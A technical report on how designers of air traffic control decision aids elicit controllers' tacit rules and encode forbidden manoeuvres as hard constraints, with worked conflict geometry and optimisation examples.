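# Encoding controllers' rules and forbidden manoeuvres in automated decision aids

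## What controllers' rules are and what a decision aid does with them

Air traffic controllers direct aircraft through controlled airspace and keep them apart. Some of their rules are written in law or in manuals. Others come from training and practice and are not fully written down. For example, an experienced controller will not use certain manoeuvres even when they would keep two aircraft legally far enough apart. A decision aid, which is software that proposes manoeuvres to the controller, is useful only if it respects such rules, because a controller who had to check and discard most of its proposals would work faster without it. Designers of decision aids for ships, aircraft cockpits and process plants have met the same problem, but most of the evidence comes from air traffic control.

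### The controller's task

Each controller is responsible for a sector, a block of airspace with fixed boundaries. Aircraft arrive from a neighbouring sector, climb, cruise or descend through it, and leave for the next one. The controller steers them with clearances, which are instructions or permissions such as "climb flight level 330" or "fly heading 270". Clearances are usually spoken over the radio. A flight level is a height in hundreds of feet, so flight level 330 is roughly 33,000 feet. A heading is a compass direction in degrees.

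Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, note that headings usually come in steps of 5 degrees, which makes 72 of them, and that an aircraft might use any of about 20 levels between 20,000 and 40,000 feet. For two aircraft, that gives over 180 single instructions, before counting speed changes or combinations. Controllers use rules to narrow these down rather than weighing them all.

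The best-known rule is the separation minimum. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Radar Control* (2009), a guide to avoiding collisions, controllers in most airspace must keep aircraft at least either 5 nautical miles (NM) apart laterally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The lateral minimum may drop to 3 NM where the radar is good enough, but the rest of this report uses 5 NM. A conflict is a predicted loss of this separation.

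International rules require controllers to keep aircraft apart and to maintain an orderly flow of traffic, as *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (2025) notes in its summary of their duties. Neighbouring sectors agree in advance where and at what level one will hand an aircraft to the other. These exit conditions rule out many easy solutions. For example, stopping an aircraft's climb may remove a conflict but deliver the aircraft to the next controller several thousand feet too low.

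### One conflict, from alert to clearance

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which BAW123 needs to climb and AEU666 is in the way. Suppose that BAW123 is level at 300, the next sector expects it at 360, and AEU666 is cruising at 330 on a track that crosses ahead.

In a US control centre, software would probably detect the problem first. *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools*, part of the Federal Aviation Administration's instructions to its controllers, describes a tool that predicts each aircraft's path from flight plans, forecast winds, aircraft performance and radar tracks. The tool displays an alert when two predicted paths come too close. The controller must then evaluate the alert and act as early as practical, while considering the surrounding traffic and the efficiency of the flights.

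The controller could solve this by holding BAW123 at 320 until AEU666 has passed, turning BAW123 away, or turning AEU666 behind BAW123 and then letting BAW123 climb. Carvell and colleagues give the turn behind as the example of good technique, which also gets BAW123 to its exit level. The controller can enter the solution as a trial plan, and the tool checks whether any alert remains. The controller then speaks the clearances, heading first and climb second, and watches the aircraft carry them out.

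An advisory would come between the alert and the trial plan. Where the controller now thinks of a solution, the aid would propose one, such as turning AEU666 twenty degrees right and then climbing BAW123. The controller could accept, change or reject it. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) places such help on a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the computer offers nothing. At levels 2, 3 and 4 it offers a full set of options, a short list and a single suggestion respectively, and the human still decides and acts. At level 10 it acts alone and disregards any human input. The council argued for low levels of automation where the outcome is uncertain. Its example is a clearance, which the pilot may be unable to follow or may follow wrongly.

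### Why meeting the minimum is not enough

In the earlier example, BAW123 is climbing towards AEU666, which is at 330. If the controller clears BAW123 to 320, it will level off 1,000 feet beneath AEU666. The two will stay separated wherever their tracks cross, even if the radio fails a second after the clearance. If the controller instead clears BAW123 straight to 360, because the predicted paths show it passing through 330 with 8 NM to spare, that also meets the minimum, provided that the pilot starts the climb promptly, the aircraft climbs as fast as predicted and the wind is as forecast. If any of these goes wrong, somebody has to give another instruction in time.

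The clearance to 320 provides ensured separation, meaning separation that would still hold if the controller gave no further instructions. Carvell and colleagues call this fail-safe method the foundation of all the technique taught on the basic course at NATS, the UK's air navigation service provider. *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* also says that controllers should allow for losing communication whenever they issue a clearance.

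The 5 NM minimum already contains a safety margin, but that margin covers only uncertainty about where the aircraft are now, so a further one is still useful to allow for late instructions. The UK Civil Aviation Authority explains that the minimum allows for the limits of the surveillance equipment. A radar that turns ten times a minute updates each position every 6 seconds. In that time an aircraft at 420 knots covers about three-quarters of a mile, and one climbing at 3,000 feet per minute gains 300 feet. If the controller misses one update, both errors double. Two aircraft flying head-on at 420 knots each close at 14 NM a minute, so they use up the whole 5 NM in about 21 seconds. In those seconds the controller has to notice, decide and speak, the pilot has to react, and a heavy aircraft has to begin its turn. The authority concludes that instructions given only in reaction come too late.

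Instructors apply this standard when they mark. Carvell and colleagues had them grade two prototype software agents on simulated traffic. Both agents got an unsatisfactory grade for safety, although neither lost separation in the runs the instructors described. For one agent, the instructor listed six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance, which was issued before the headings it needed. The equivalent in the example above would be climbing BAW123 first and turning AEU666 afterwards. The aircraft might end up just as far apart, but until the turn was issued, their separation would depend on an instruction that nobody had given.

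Kent and colleagues put the idea in a form that a computer can check. Their agent simulates every aircraft following its last clearance for 15 minutes without radio contact, and it treats any loss of separation in that simulation like any other conflict. The test also shows why levels ensure separation more simply than turns do. An aircraft that has levelled off stays at its level, while one on an open-ended heading keeps going, perhaps out of the sector or towards a third aircraft.

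### Four sources of rules

Some controllers' rules are taught techniques, such as ensured separation. Others come from law, local procedure or personal habit. An aid's designers need to know where each rule comes from, because the source determines who may change the rule.

Some rules come from law, such as the rule that two aircraft meeting head-on must each turn right. The law also sets requirements for controllers' training, in UK Regulation 2015/340. The Civil Aviation Authority groups these requirements by type of control, and NATS maps them to its own objectives. Carvell and colleagues count 39 objectives that can be measured in a practical assessment. One of them, "Appreciate relative velocity between aircraft", gives a programmer very little detail to encode.

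Procedures vary between facilities. When US controllers deliver aircraft to a schedule, the FAA's *Section 1. General* requires them to meet each scheduled time to within one minute, but a facility directive may exempt particular sectors. An aid that contained only the national rule would be wrong in those sectors, and its designers would find the exemption only in the facility's directive.

Taught technique comes from the training college and the instructors. It includes ensured separation and turning one aircraft behind another, the manoeuvre that freed BAW123 to climb. Other solutions to that conflict are legal, but trainees learn this one because it works reliably and leaves the aircraft where they need to be.

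Personal habit accounts for the differences that remain between controllers with the same licence, sector and training. One may prefer to solve a crossing conflict by changing an aircraft's level, another by turning it early. Kent and colleagues say that expertise varies with experience, specialisation and region. They propose to record where controllers disagree with their agent's ranking of manoeuvres, but leave this to future work, so their paper does not show how much of the variation is personal.

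The four sources overlap in practice, and sometimes they pull apart. When two aircraft converge at the same height, the law of the air requires the one that has the other on its right to give way, and the other to hold its course. A controller who is in radio contact only with the aircraft that should hold its course may well turn it left, to pass behind the other, as the UK Civil Aviation Authority points out. Software that knew only the legal rule would reject a sensible decision. (It would have some reason to worry, though, because the other pilot may at that moment be turning as the law requires.)

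### Tacit rules, prohibitions and preferences

A rule is tacit when people follow it dependably but cannot, or at least do not, state it completely. Often part of it is written down. The head-on rule fits into one sentence, but the UK Civil Aviation Authority lists nine questions that the sentence leaves open, including whether it binds controllers or only pilots, how nearly head-on "approximately" is, how large the turn should be, and what happens if the tracks are offset so that two right turns would make the paths cross. The authority's answer to all nine is that it depends on the circumstances. Controllers still answer them within seconds, so they must be using conditions that are not in the text. A programmer has to find out those conditions, which are the tacit part of the rule.

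The same guide gives two pieces of advice that look similar but need quite different treatment in software. Both are for emergencies, when aircraft are losing separation or have already lost it, but the difference also applies to routine work. When two aircraft are crossing at right angles, turning one behind the other is "likely to be better" than turning it ahead. When an aircraft is climbing towards another in level flight, the controller should consider levelling off the climbing aircraft, "but not at the level of the other aircraft!"

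The advice to turn behind is a preference. It ranks manoeuvres that are all permitted, and a good enough reason can outweigh it. The warning about the other aircraft's level is a prohibition, and when its conditions hold, no saving of fuel or time justifies an exception. If an aid gives 50 penalty points to a turn ahead and 1 to every extra mile flown, it will propose the turn ahead whenever the alternatives add more than 50 miles. That is reasonable for a preference, though the number 50 is open to argument. It is a mistake to treat a prohibition this way, because a larger penalty makes the forbidden manoeuvre rarer without ruling it out.

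A rule is a prohibition if no other consideration can outweigh it while its conditions hold. Those conditions can be narrow: levelling off at 330 may be forbidden only until AEU666 is well clear. A strong preference may apply in nearly every situation, but other considerations can still outweigh it. The two are hard to tell apart by watching what a controller does. A controller who has never turned an aircraft ahead of another in two hundred conflicts may regard the manoeuvre as forbidden, or may have had a better option each time.

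### What present tools do

Carvell and colleagues state that no system in operation automates the controller's decisions, and that current tools identify conflicts and predict flight paths without suggesting what to do. This still seems right for conflict resolution. The US tool described above tests a solution that the controller has thought of. The eATM Portal's *Enhanced ATC System Support to the Tactical Controller*, an entry in the plan for modernising European air traffic management, describes a display of available and occupied levels and a "what-if" function for testing a path. This comes close to advice, because marking level 320 as free and 330 as occupied narrows the controller's choice.

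But the statement is too broad if taken literally. The FAA's *Section 25. Time‐Based Flow Management (TBFM)* lists a function that gives en route controllers automated speed advisories, which are suggested actions. They are meant to get aircraft to a set point on schedule, not to resolve conflicts. The FAA ranks separation above the schedule, so even this modest kind of advisory depends on controllers knowing which rule takes priority.

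Tools that propose conflict resolutions are still being tested. Carvell and colleagues say that ARGOS, a Eurocontrol prototype, is the closest to use but is not yet in operation. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* reports that developers were validating another digital assistant in a test room at a French aviation school. The division of labour between controllers and automation has changed slowly. In 1998 the National Research Council already described conflict resolution as the controller's work, with some automated assistance.

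### The steps of the job

To build an aid that follows controllers' rules, designers first elicit the rules from controllers, who may never have put them into words. They then sort the rules by source and by whether each one forbids an action or only ranks options. They have to do this before encoding the rules, because a prohibition belongs in the software as a hard constraint, which every advisory must satisfy, while a preference can become a penalty or an ordering. Next they account for exceptions, such as the exempted sector, the aircraft that has already passed, and the pilot who is not on the frequency. Where controllers disagree, the designers also have to choose whether the aid will follow one person's rules or a group's. Then they test the aid, with controllers among the judges, because both of those prototype agents would have passed a test that only counted lost separations.

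## Getting the rules from controllers

To get rules from controllers, a design team can read their training material, interview them, ask about past incidents, replay simulated traffic while they comment on it, put disputed cases to them and record their eye movements. This order is sensible because the easier methods supply questions for the harder ones. In the 1980s, builders of an expert system for air traffic control worked with a team of experienced controllers to capture both formal and informal rules. The main difficulty is that even an honest explanation may differ from what the controller does.

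### Training material

Training material is easy to consult and often gives a technique together with its limits. According to *Conflict Solving*, a training text, speed control suits conflicts that are still some way off, because a change of speed takes time to produce separation. Its effect is less obvious than that of a turn or a new level, so the controller has to monitor the pair more closely. Cruising speeds also limit its use. For example, getting an Airbus A380 to follow a Boeing 737 by speed control is likely to be impractical, though not impossible. A programmer could encode most of this as conditions without asking anyone.

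Other passages make sense only with some background. In the same text, a level change of 1,000 feet can solve a crossing conflict, but a converging one normally needs at least 2,000 feet. The usual reason is that eastbound aircraft fly at odd levels, such as 350, and westbound aircraft at even ones, such as 360, so a change of 1,000 feet puts an aircraft at a level used by oncoming traffic. A crossing aircraft can return to a level for its own direction within minutes, but one joining another on the same route may have to stay at the new level, which the controller must first coordinate with the next sector.

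Training material leaves out much of what experienced controllers have worked out for themselves, sometimes on purpose. D'Arcy and Della Rocco (2001) explain in *Air Traffic Control Specialist Decision Making and Strategic Planning* that US instructors once had orders not to teach their personal techniques, in the belief that trainees should develop their own preferences.

A team can also borrow rules from published research. *A knowledge‐based conflict resolution tool for en‐route air traffic controllers* describes a tool built this way, with the rules arranged in a decision tree that produces eight kinds of separation strategy for a pair of aircraft. This is a quick way to start, but research papers are unlikely to contain the habits and exemptions of the unit that will use the aid.

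### Interviews

Interviews can uncover rules that no document contains, if controllers know they follow them. For their FAA survey, D'Arcy and Della Rocco interviewed 103 US controllers and kept the 100 complete interviews. An experienced supervisor conducted half of the interviews and a human factors researcher conducted the other half. Each interview was private and lasted about 45 minutes. The 26 main questions were all open-ended, because people who see a list of possible answers tend to limit their answers to it.

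The controllers gave rules and conditions, but they also disagreed a good deal. If it was unclear whether a conflict would develop, 62 controllers thought it was sometimes better to wait and see, while 34 would always act at once. Much of this difference came from the kind of work they did. Among en route controllers, 54 of 66 would sometimes wait, but only 8 of the 30 who handled traffic at or near airports would do so. A team that interviewed only the second group might have encoded "always act at once" as a general rule.

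Controllers also disagreed about how to choose a solution. Under high workload, 43 took the first satisfactory one they thought of, and 36 made sure to consider alternatives. Sixty-five always tried to have a backup plan before giving the first clearance, but 16 had none.

All of this is self-reported, and the answers to one question show why a team should check it. The interviewers asked whether novices or experienced controllers more often "bet on the come", which means relying on a situation to turn out well before it has done so, roughly the opposite of ensured separation. The 20 controllers who named novices had an average of 20.1 years of experience, the 31 who saw no difference had 17.9, and the 15 who named experienced controllers had 14.4. Even the last group were not novices, but the trend is fairly clear. The longer controllers had worked, the more likely they were to attribute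 the habit to novices, so a team that interviewed only veterans would get a flattering account of how they work.

### Critical incidents

An interviewer can ask about one event that the controller remembers well, because general questions tend to get general answers. At NASA, Lee and colleagues interviewed 12 retired controllers about times when the system had degraded because of technology, the environment or people. Such events are a good source of exceptions because they show which rules a controller did and didn't follow under pressure.

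It helps to take the event in stages, as *Applying the Model of Expert ATC Decision-Making* does for a single loss of separation. When the controller intervenes, the signs to look for include clearances, changes of speed or direction, and a change in the controller's tone of voice. For the outcome, they include the return to stability and any incident report. An interviewer could go through the same stages and ask at each one what the controller had refused to do, and why.

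The method misses some prohibitions. If every controller in a unit avoids a manoeuvre, it causes no incidents for them to describe. Incidents are also rare and memorable by definition, so they provide little evidence of how a controller routinely chooses between two safe solutions.

### Simulator replay with commentary

In a replay, controllers handle simulated traffic and then explain a recording of their own work. They all talk about the same situation, whereas in an interview each may have a different one in mind. Meyer, Boonsong and colleagues used this method in *Mapping the Decision-Making Process of Conflict Detection and Resolution in En-Route Control* with 13 Swedish controllers, who averaged nearly 17 years of experience.

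The researchers used a simple conflict in which a Boeing 737 and a Boeing 777 flew at flight level 360 on tracks that crossed at right angles. A third aircraft 1,000 feet above them and a fourth 1,000 feet below restricted the obvious solution of a climb or descent. If the controller did nothing, the 737 and 777 would come within 5 NM of each other after about five and a half minutes and reach the same point 25 seconds later.

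Afterwards each controller answered general questions and then watched the replay, with a red circle marking where they had been looking, and could pause it to explain their intentions. The researchers sorted the comments by stage of the task and counted 16 decision cues, meaning considerations that affected what the controller did. Twelve of the 13 controllers mentioned flight level when describing how they detect conflicts. Twelve mentioned the predicted miss distance when describing how they choose a solution, and seven mentioned where an aircraft would begin its descent. Eleven preferred to send an aircraft direct to a point further along its route. Meyer and colleagues suggest this is because it gives the pilot little extra work.

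In their comments, some controllers also said they would leave a pair alone with a predicted miss distance below 5 NM if they expected the wind to increase it to 5 NM plus a margin. They would do so only in simple traffic, when they could watch the pair and step in if necessary. A training text would be unlikely to recommend this rule, which is hard to reconcile with ensured separation. Before encoding it, a team would have to find out whether the unit accepts it as an exception or whether some controllers have merely got used to it.

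The study has limits, most of which Meyer and colleagues acknowledge. Because other traffic restricted climbs and descents, the preference for direct routes may not carry over to other conflicts. The controllers also made more comments the longer they studied the replay. Meyer and colleagues attribute this to the effort of recalling the situation and finding reasonable explanations for the recording, so some explanations may have come to mind only afterwards. The group was also small, with 13 people. If one controller in ten follows a certain rule, a random group of 13 has about a 25% chance (0.9 to the power of 13) of including none of them.

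A team without a simulator can watch controllers at work. For *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022) observed two controllers on duty at Eurocontrol's Maastricht centre for two hours each, and discussed their thinking with them when traffic allowed. They used these sessions and earlier research to draw flowcharts of how controllers detect and resolve conflicts.

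In the detection chart, the controller first checks whether two aircraft are at the same level or will cross each other's levels. If so, the controller checks whether their tracks converge, and only then works out whether they will reach the same place at the same time. In the resolution chart, the controller first decides whether the conflict needs immediate action. If it does, the controller recalls a routine solution and invents a new one only if the routine one is unacceptable.

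The charts are useful because they show where each rule belongs. "Wait and see if the conflict is far off" is an answer to the first question in the resolution chart, while "at right angles, send the slower aircraft behind the faster" is a routine solution. But the authors had not yet validated the charts, and two controllers are too few to reveal much variation. The authors aimed to capture the most common order of steps, so the charts could easily omit a rare prohibition.

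De Rooij and colleagues also report three findings from Kirwan and Flynn's 2002 study of resolution strategies for Eurocontrol. Controllers tend to solve conflicts one pair at a time. Under high workload, they generally prefer to act at once so that they don't have to monitor the pair, and they often leave larger margins. The first habit can mislead a programmer, because a controller who describes a conflict as between two aircraft may have checked the rest of the traffic without mentioning it. Kent and colleagues warn that software which settles a local conflict without looking further ahead may create a worse one downstream. The interviewer should therefore ask which other aircraft would have changed the decision.

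### Disputed cases and panels

Where interviews or replays show that controllers disagree, the team can show them the same traffic conflict again and change one detail at a time. For example, one controller might turn AEU666 behind BAW123, while another might stop BAW123's climb. The team can move the crossing point closer, add a third aircraft or make the turn longer, and note when either controller changes their solution. This can reveal conditions that neither mentioned because both took them for granted. The method is slow, and the team can only vary details it has thought of.

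Settling such disputes by having controllers discuss them until they agree risks groupthink, in which members of a group converge on one view and keep their doubts to themselves. A junior controller may not want to contradict an instructor, and controllers of any rank may be reluctant to admit to colleagues that they take shortcuts. In D'Arcy and Della Rocco's survey, 15 controllers reported that their colleagues avoid asking for help because it looks like weakness. A panel may therefore endorse the rule that everyone was taught, even if half of its members depart from it every day.

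To reduce this risk, the team can collect each controller's answer in private before any discussion, and keep the dissenting answers afterwards. An explanation that changes a controller's mind is worth recording, because it often contains the reason for the rule. Any disagreement that remains may be real. Measuring it and deciding whose rules the aid should follow are separate problems.

### Eye tracking

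Eye tracking records which aircraft and labels a controller looked at, when, and in what order. The controller doesn't have to explain anything, but Meyer and colleagues point out that gaze data alone cannot show what the controller was trying to do. They therefore used the recordings to prompt comments, and left testing the resulting ideas with eye tracking alone to a later study.

Such a test can catch errors in what experts say. In an earlier study of airport towers, which Meyer and colleagues summarise, three instructors watched recordings with the gaze marked on them and identified six scanning patterns. The researchers then searched the recordings for these patterns and confirmed four. The other two may have been wrong, or the search may have been unable to find them, but a team should not encode them on the instructors' word alone.

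Gaze recordings are most useful to an aid's designers for checking the conditions controllers attach to their rules. If a controller says that a turn depends on whether a third aircraft is in the way, the recording should normally show the controller looking at that aircraft before giving the clearance. A missing look is stronger evidence against the stated condition than a look is for it, since a controller can look at an aircraft without taking it into account.

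### Why stated rules and behaviour differ

One explanation comes from the psychologist Gary Klein, whose work D'Arcy and Della Rocco review. After watching firefighters and other experts, Klein concluded that they make most decisions without comparing options. They recognise the type of situation, think of the usual response, check that it will work and carry it out. If controllers do the same, an interviewer who asks "Why did you choose a turn over a level change?" is asking about a comparison the controller may never have made. The controller will probably still give a sensible reason for the turn, but that reason may not be what led to it.

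*Why do Controllers Choose the Conflict Resolution Maneuvers that They Do?* (Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues, 2021) offers some support for this. The researchers gave 13 undergraduates who knew some air traffic control six kinds of conflict, in which the aircraft were crossing, converging or overtaking, and either level or changing level. They expected the students to choose manoeuvres that worked well and kept their workload low, but the students preferred vertical manoeuvres, even though these led to a higher workload than the alternatives. The researchers concluded that the students were following predetermined rules about altitude, speed and heading, regardless of workload.

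Students may rely on textbook rules more than controllers with twenty years of practice do, so the result may not hold for experts. But it does show that a plausible reason for a preference can be wrong. An aid built on the assumption that controllers change levels because it is easier would suggest a turn whenever its workload estimate was lower for a turn, but these students would probably still have wanted the level change. A team should therefore record the rule and the reason separately, and check both.

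### A record for one rule

Writing every rule in the same form makes gaps and disagreements easier to see. The record below has fields for the situation, the action, the reason, the exceptions, the source and the strength of the rule. It is filled in for the rule "do not turn an aircraft across the front of another", with illustrative entries that do not come from any unit's controllers.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
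|---|---|
| Situation | Two aircraft are level at the same flight level. Their tracks cross at roughly a right angle, and the predicted miss distance is below 5 NM. |
| Action barred | A heading that takes either aircraft across the other's track ahead of it. |
| Reason | The other aircraft keeps flying towards the point where the paths will cross, so a late turn or a wrong speed estimate reduces the miss distance. |
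| Exceptions | The aircraft have 1,000 feet between them and will keep it. Separation is already lost, and a turn ahead is the quickest way to restore it. |
| Source | Taught technique. Add which controllers confirmed it, when, and in which replayed conflicts. |
| Strength | Undecided until controllers have answered the questions below. |

Recording the reason for a rule helps the team judge cases that nobody discussed. For example, controllers may turn an aircraft behind crossing traffic rather than ahead of it because the crossing aircraft's own movement then carries it out of the way. If that is the reason, the rule should matter less when the crossing aircraft is about to turn off its track. The team can ask the controllers about that case. If they still refuse to turn an aircraft ahead, the recorded reason is wrong or incomplete.

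### Telling prohibitions from preferences

We can learn little from the earlier example of a controller who turned no aircraft ahead in 200 conflicts. If the conflicts were independent and each offered a fair opportunity to turn an aircraft ahead, the record is still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with the controller doing so up to 1.5% of the time. If a turn ahead was a serious option in only 20 of the conflicts, that figure rises to about 14%. Direct questions are more informative, especially when they describe situations in which the barred action is attractive.

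| Question | Answer that suggests a prohibition | Answer that suggests a preference |
|---|---|---|
| The turn behind adds 60 miles and the turn ahead adds none. What would you do? | Turn behind, or find a solution that uses levels. | Turn ahead, because 60 miles is too much. |
| Another aircraft blocks the turn behind. What now? | Change a level or move the other aircraft, but still not turn ahead. | Turn ahead, with a larger margin. |
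| A colleague is about to turn an aircraft ahead, with a predicted miss distance of 8 NM. Would you step in? | Yes, at once. | No, although I would have done it differently. |

Controllers often answer "it depends", and the team then has to find out on what. If the answer is that the aircraft are 1,000 feet apart, the controller has named a condition under which the rule does not apply. The team records that condition in the exceptions field, and the rule can still be a prohibition. If the answer is that the flight is already 40 minutes late, the controller is letting a gain outweigh the rule, so the rule is a preference. Some answers split the rule in two, and the team should then write a separate record for each strength. For example, a controller might never turn an aircraft ahead of another when the predicted miss distance is below 8 NM, but merely dislike doing so above that.

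The team should check spoken answers in the simulator, because controllers may sound stricter than they are. Meyer and colleagues used two extra aircraft to restrict climbs and descents in their scenario, and a team could use extra traffic in the same way to block the turn behind. If a controller then turns an aircraft ahead when none of the recorded exceptions applies, either the rule is a preference or the record lacks an exception. The team can ask the controller which it is during the replay.

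### Drafting records with a language model

One hundred 45-minute interviews produce 75 hours of speech, and somebody has to find the rules in it. A language model could help by going through the transcripts and manuals, filling in draft records and grouping those that seem to describe the same rule.

A model asked to complete a record may supply a reason that is common in aviation writing but that the controller never gave. It may also change the strength of a rule. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's advice that a turn behind is "likely to be better" could become "always turn behind", which would change a preference into a prohibition. Meyer and colleagues had to merge the controllers' varied wording into one set of cues. A model could do that quickly, but it could wrongly group statements from two controllers who use similar words for different conditions.

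The team can guard against this by requiring the exact source passage for every entry and leaving a field empty where there is none. People should also draft records from a sample of the transcripts without seeing the model's version, so the team can count the rules the model missed and the ones it invented. The controller who gave the interview should then correct the draft, starting with each rule's exceptions and strength. Even a perfect draft can contain only what somebody said or wrote, so it does not replace the replays.

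## Writing forbidden manoeuvres as constraints

Once controllers have confirmed that a rule is a prohibition, a programmer must turn it into a test that software can apply to every possible advisory. The programmer can remove the manoeuvre from the list of options, add inequalities to an optimiser, write the rule in temporal logic, or filter the output of a learned policy. Each method can guarantee that predicted flight paths obey the rule, but that guarantee is only as reliable as the predictions.

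### A worked encounter

Aircraft A is at (0, 0) and flies east. Aircraft B is at (40, −36), which is 40 NM east and 36 NM south of A, and flies north. Both are at the same level and cover 8 NM a minute (480 knots). B reaches the point where the tracks cross after 4.5 minutes and A reaches it after 5, so B passes ahead of A, but too closely to keep the required separation.

The miss distance is |r × v| / |v|, where r is B's position relative to A and v is B's velocity relative to A. Here r is (40, −36) and v is (0, 8) − (8, 0), or (−8, 8). The cross product r × v is 40 × 8 − (−36) × (−8) = 32, and the relative speed |v| is 11.3 NM a minute, so the aircraft will pass 2.8 NM apart. They will lose separation in about 4 minutes and 23 seconds. The sign of r × v shows who passes ahead. In this encounter a positive result means that B does, and a negative one means that A does. (If B came from A's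 left, the signs would swap.)

The table gives the results if A turns at once and B carries on.

| Turn by A | Miss distance | Passes ahead | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 NM | B | Too close |
| Right 5° | 5.2 NM | B | Permitted |
| Right 10° | 7.5 NM | B | Permitted |
| Right 15° | 9.8 NM | B | Permitted |
| Left 15° | 4.2 NM | A | Too close, and crosses ahead |
| Left 25° | 8.9 NM | A | Meets the minimum, but crosses ahead |

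The illustrative rule in the rule record prohibits turning across the front of another aircraft. A left turn of 25° breaks this rule, although it leaves more room than a right turn of 10°. Software that checked only the 5 NM minimum would accept the left turn, and might rank it above the right turn because of its larger margin.

The prohibition in the record must apply when the miss distance predicted before the turn is below 5 NM. A programmer could easily recalculate the distance after the turn instead. A left turn of 25° would then give 8.9 NM, the condition would no longer hold, and the software would never bar a turn ahead that meets the minimum.

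The figures assume that A changes heading instantly. Erzberger and Heere, in *Algorithm and Operational Concept for Resolving Short-Range Conflicts*, give the real turn rate as g tan φ / V, where g is gravitational acceleration, φ the bank angle and V the airspeed. At 480 knots and an illustrative bank of 20°, that is about 0.8° a second, so a 25° turn takes 30 seconds. When the loss of separation is more than about two minutes away, software can first assume instant turns and then correct the path with a proper flight model. When it is closer than that, the turn takes up most of the manoeuvre, so the software has to model it from the start.

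### Why a penalty is not a prohibition

Suppose that the aid charges 1 point per degree of turn and 10 points for crossing ahead, and proposes the cheapest turn in the table that meets the minimum. That is the right turn of 5°, at 5 points, and the penalty seems to work. Now suppose that other traffic blocks every right turn smaller than 40°. A right turn of 40° costs 40 points and the left turn of 25° costs 25 + 10 = 35, so the aid proposes the barred manoeuvre. (A left turn of 20° would pass at 6.5 NM and cost only 30 points, if the aid considered it.)

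With a penalty of 20, the forbidden manoeuvre scores 45 points and the right turn 40, so the aid chooses the right turn. If traffic forces a right turn of 50°, however, the aid chooses the forbidden manoeuvre again. The penalty is certain to exclude the manoeuvre only if it exceeds the largest advantage the manoeuvre could ever have over a permitted one. If the aid counts only the size of turns and never proposes one above 90°, 91 points would be enough. But a real aid would also count fuel, delay and the effect on other flights, and each new term can raise the penalty required. Someone who later adjusts the weight on delay could weaken the prohibition without knowing it.

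In the formalism of *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), a weighted sum ranks all its rules equally, so better compliance with one rule can offset worse compliance with another, at a rate set by the weights.

### Removing options from a list

The simplest way to enforce a prohibition is to delete the barred options before the aid ranks the rest, which programmers call applying a mask. Aircraft A has only 72 headings to test, and each test takes a few multiplications. A deleted turn cannot appear on the controller's screen, even if a learned model ranks the remaining options. The software can also record which rule removed each option, which helps explain to a controller why the aid did not propose the obvious turn.

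The mask restricts only the aid, so the controller can still give the barred clearance. It also blocks only the instructions it tests for. The record bars headings, but A can cross first without turning if B slows down. A mask on headings would allow an instruction for B to slow to 420 knots, which would bring B to the crossing point about nine seconds after A. The separate check for the 5 NM minimum would reject this instruction, but not one that let A cross well ahead. The team therefore has to ask controllers whether they object to the turn or to A crossing first.

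Plans with several instructions take more work to check, because two instructions that each pass the test alone may break the rule when combined. The roughly 180 single instructions for two aircraft make more than 32,000 ordered pairs.

### Inequalities in an optimiser

Without needing a list, an optimiser searches the paths that the aircraft could fly for the one that minimises an objective while satisfying a set of inequalities. Separation is awkward to write this way because requiring aircraft to be at least 5 NM apart leaves a hole in the middle of the permitted region. *Constraining the Sense of Conflict Resolution* (Richards, 2011) uses mixed-integer linear programming, which combines linear inequalities with variables that can only be 0 or 1.

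Let x be how far A is east of B, and y how far A is north of B. The aircraft are far enough apart if at least one of these holds: x ≥ 5, −x ≥ 5, y ≥ 5 or −y ≥ 5. Each inequality gets its own switch b and a very large number M, so that x ≥ 5, for example, becomes x ≥ 5 − M × b. The original inequality applies if b is 0, but if b is 1, the right-hand side is so far below zero that the new inequality always holds. The four switches must add up to at most 3 at every time step, so that at least one of the original inequalities applies.

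These inequalities describe a square around B rather than a circle, so they are stricter than the real minimum at the corners. In the worked encounter, they would reject the 5° right turn, which keeps the aircraft at least 5.2 NM apart, and accept the 10° turn. They also apply only at the chosen time steps. If neither aircraft turns and the software checks every two minutes, it finds them 8 NM apart from east to west at minute 4 and 12 NM apart from north to south at minute 6, but misses the conflict in between. Richards describes a fix that stops paths from cutting the corner of the square between two steps.

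The switches also show which side of B aircraft A is on, and Richards uses this to control who passes ahead. At the start, A is north-west of B. If A passes behind, the line from B to A swings anticlockwise, through west and south. If A passes ahead, it swings clockwise, through north and east. His constraint counts the moves from one side of the square to the next and requires at least one more move in the chosen direction than in the other. To bar A from crossing ahead, the programmer requires an anticlockwise swing. Banning left turns instead would work poorly, because an aircraft may turn right, left and right again within one resolution.

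Richards designed the constraint so that a human supervisor could steer the optimiser one conflict at a time, but software could also set it from a standing rule. In his tests on a desktop computer, two-aircraft problems took about 0.6 seconds with or without the constraint. Three-aircraft problems took 11.1 seconds without it and between 11.7 and 52.2 seconds with it. Adding one more constraint sometimes made the search much faster and sometimes slower. A 52-second search would take up a fifth of the time left in the worked encounter. Computers have improved since 2011, but such variation would still be a nuisance in live use.

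If the search runs to the end, it is guaranteed either to return a path that satisfies every inequality or to show that none exists, but only within the optimiser's simplified model of flight. That model covers only horizontal movement, and Richards tested it in an invented circular sector.

### Rules over a whole trajectory

Some prohibitions concern the order of events. BAW123 must stay below flight level 330 until AEU666 is clear, and a test of one moment at a time cannot express "until". Temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, so the programmer can write the rule as a single formula:

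(BAW123 is below 330) until (AEU666 is clear)

A checker then tests whether the formula holds for a predicted trajectory, meaning the positions of all the aircraft over time. Exceptions can be added as further conditions. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, describes a system that bans crossing a solid line but has an added layer that lets a car cross with caution to pass a stalled vehicle.

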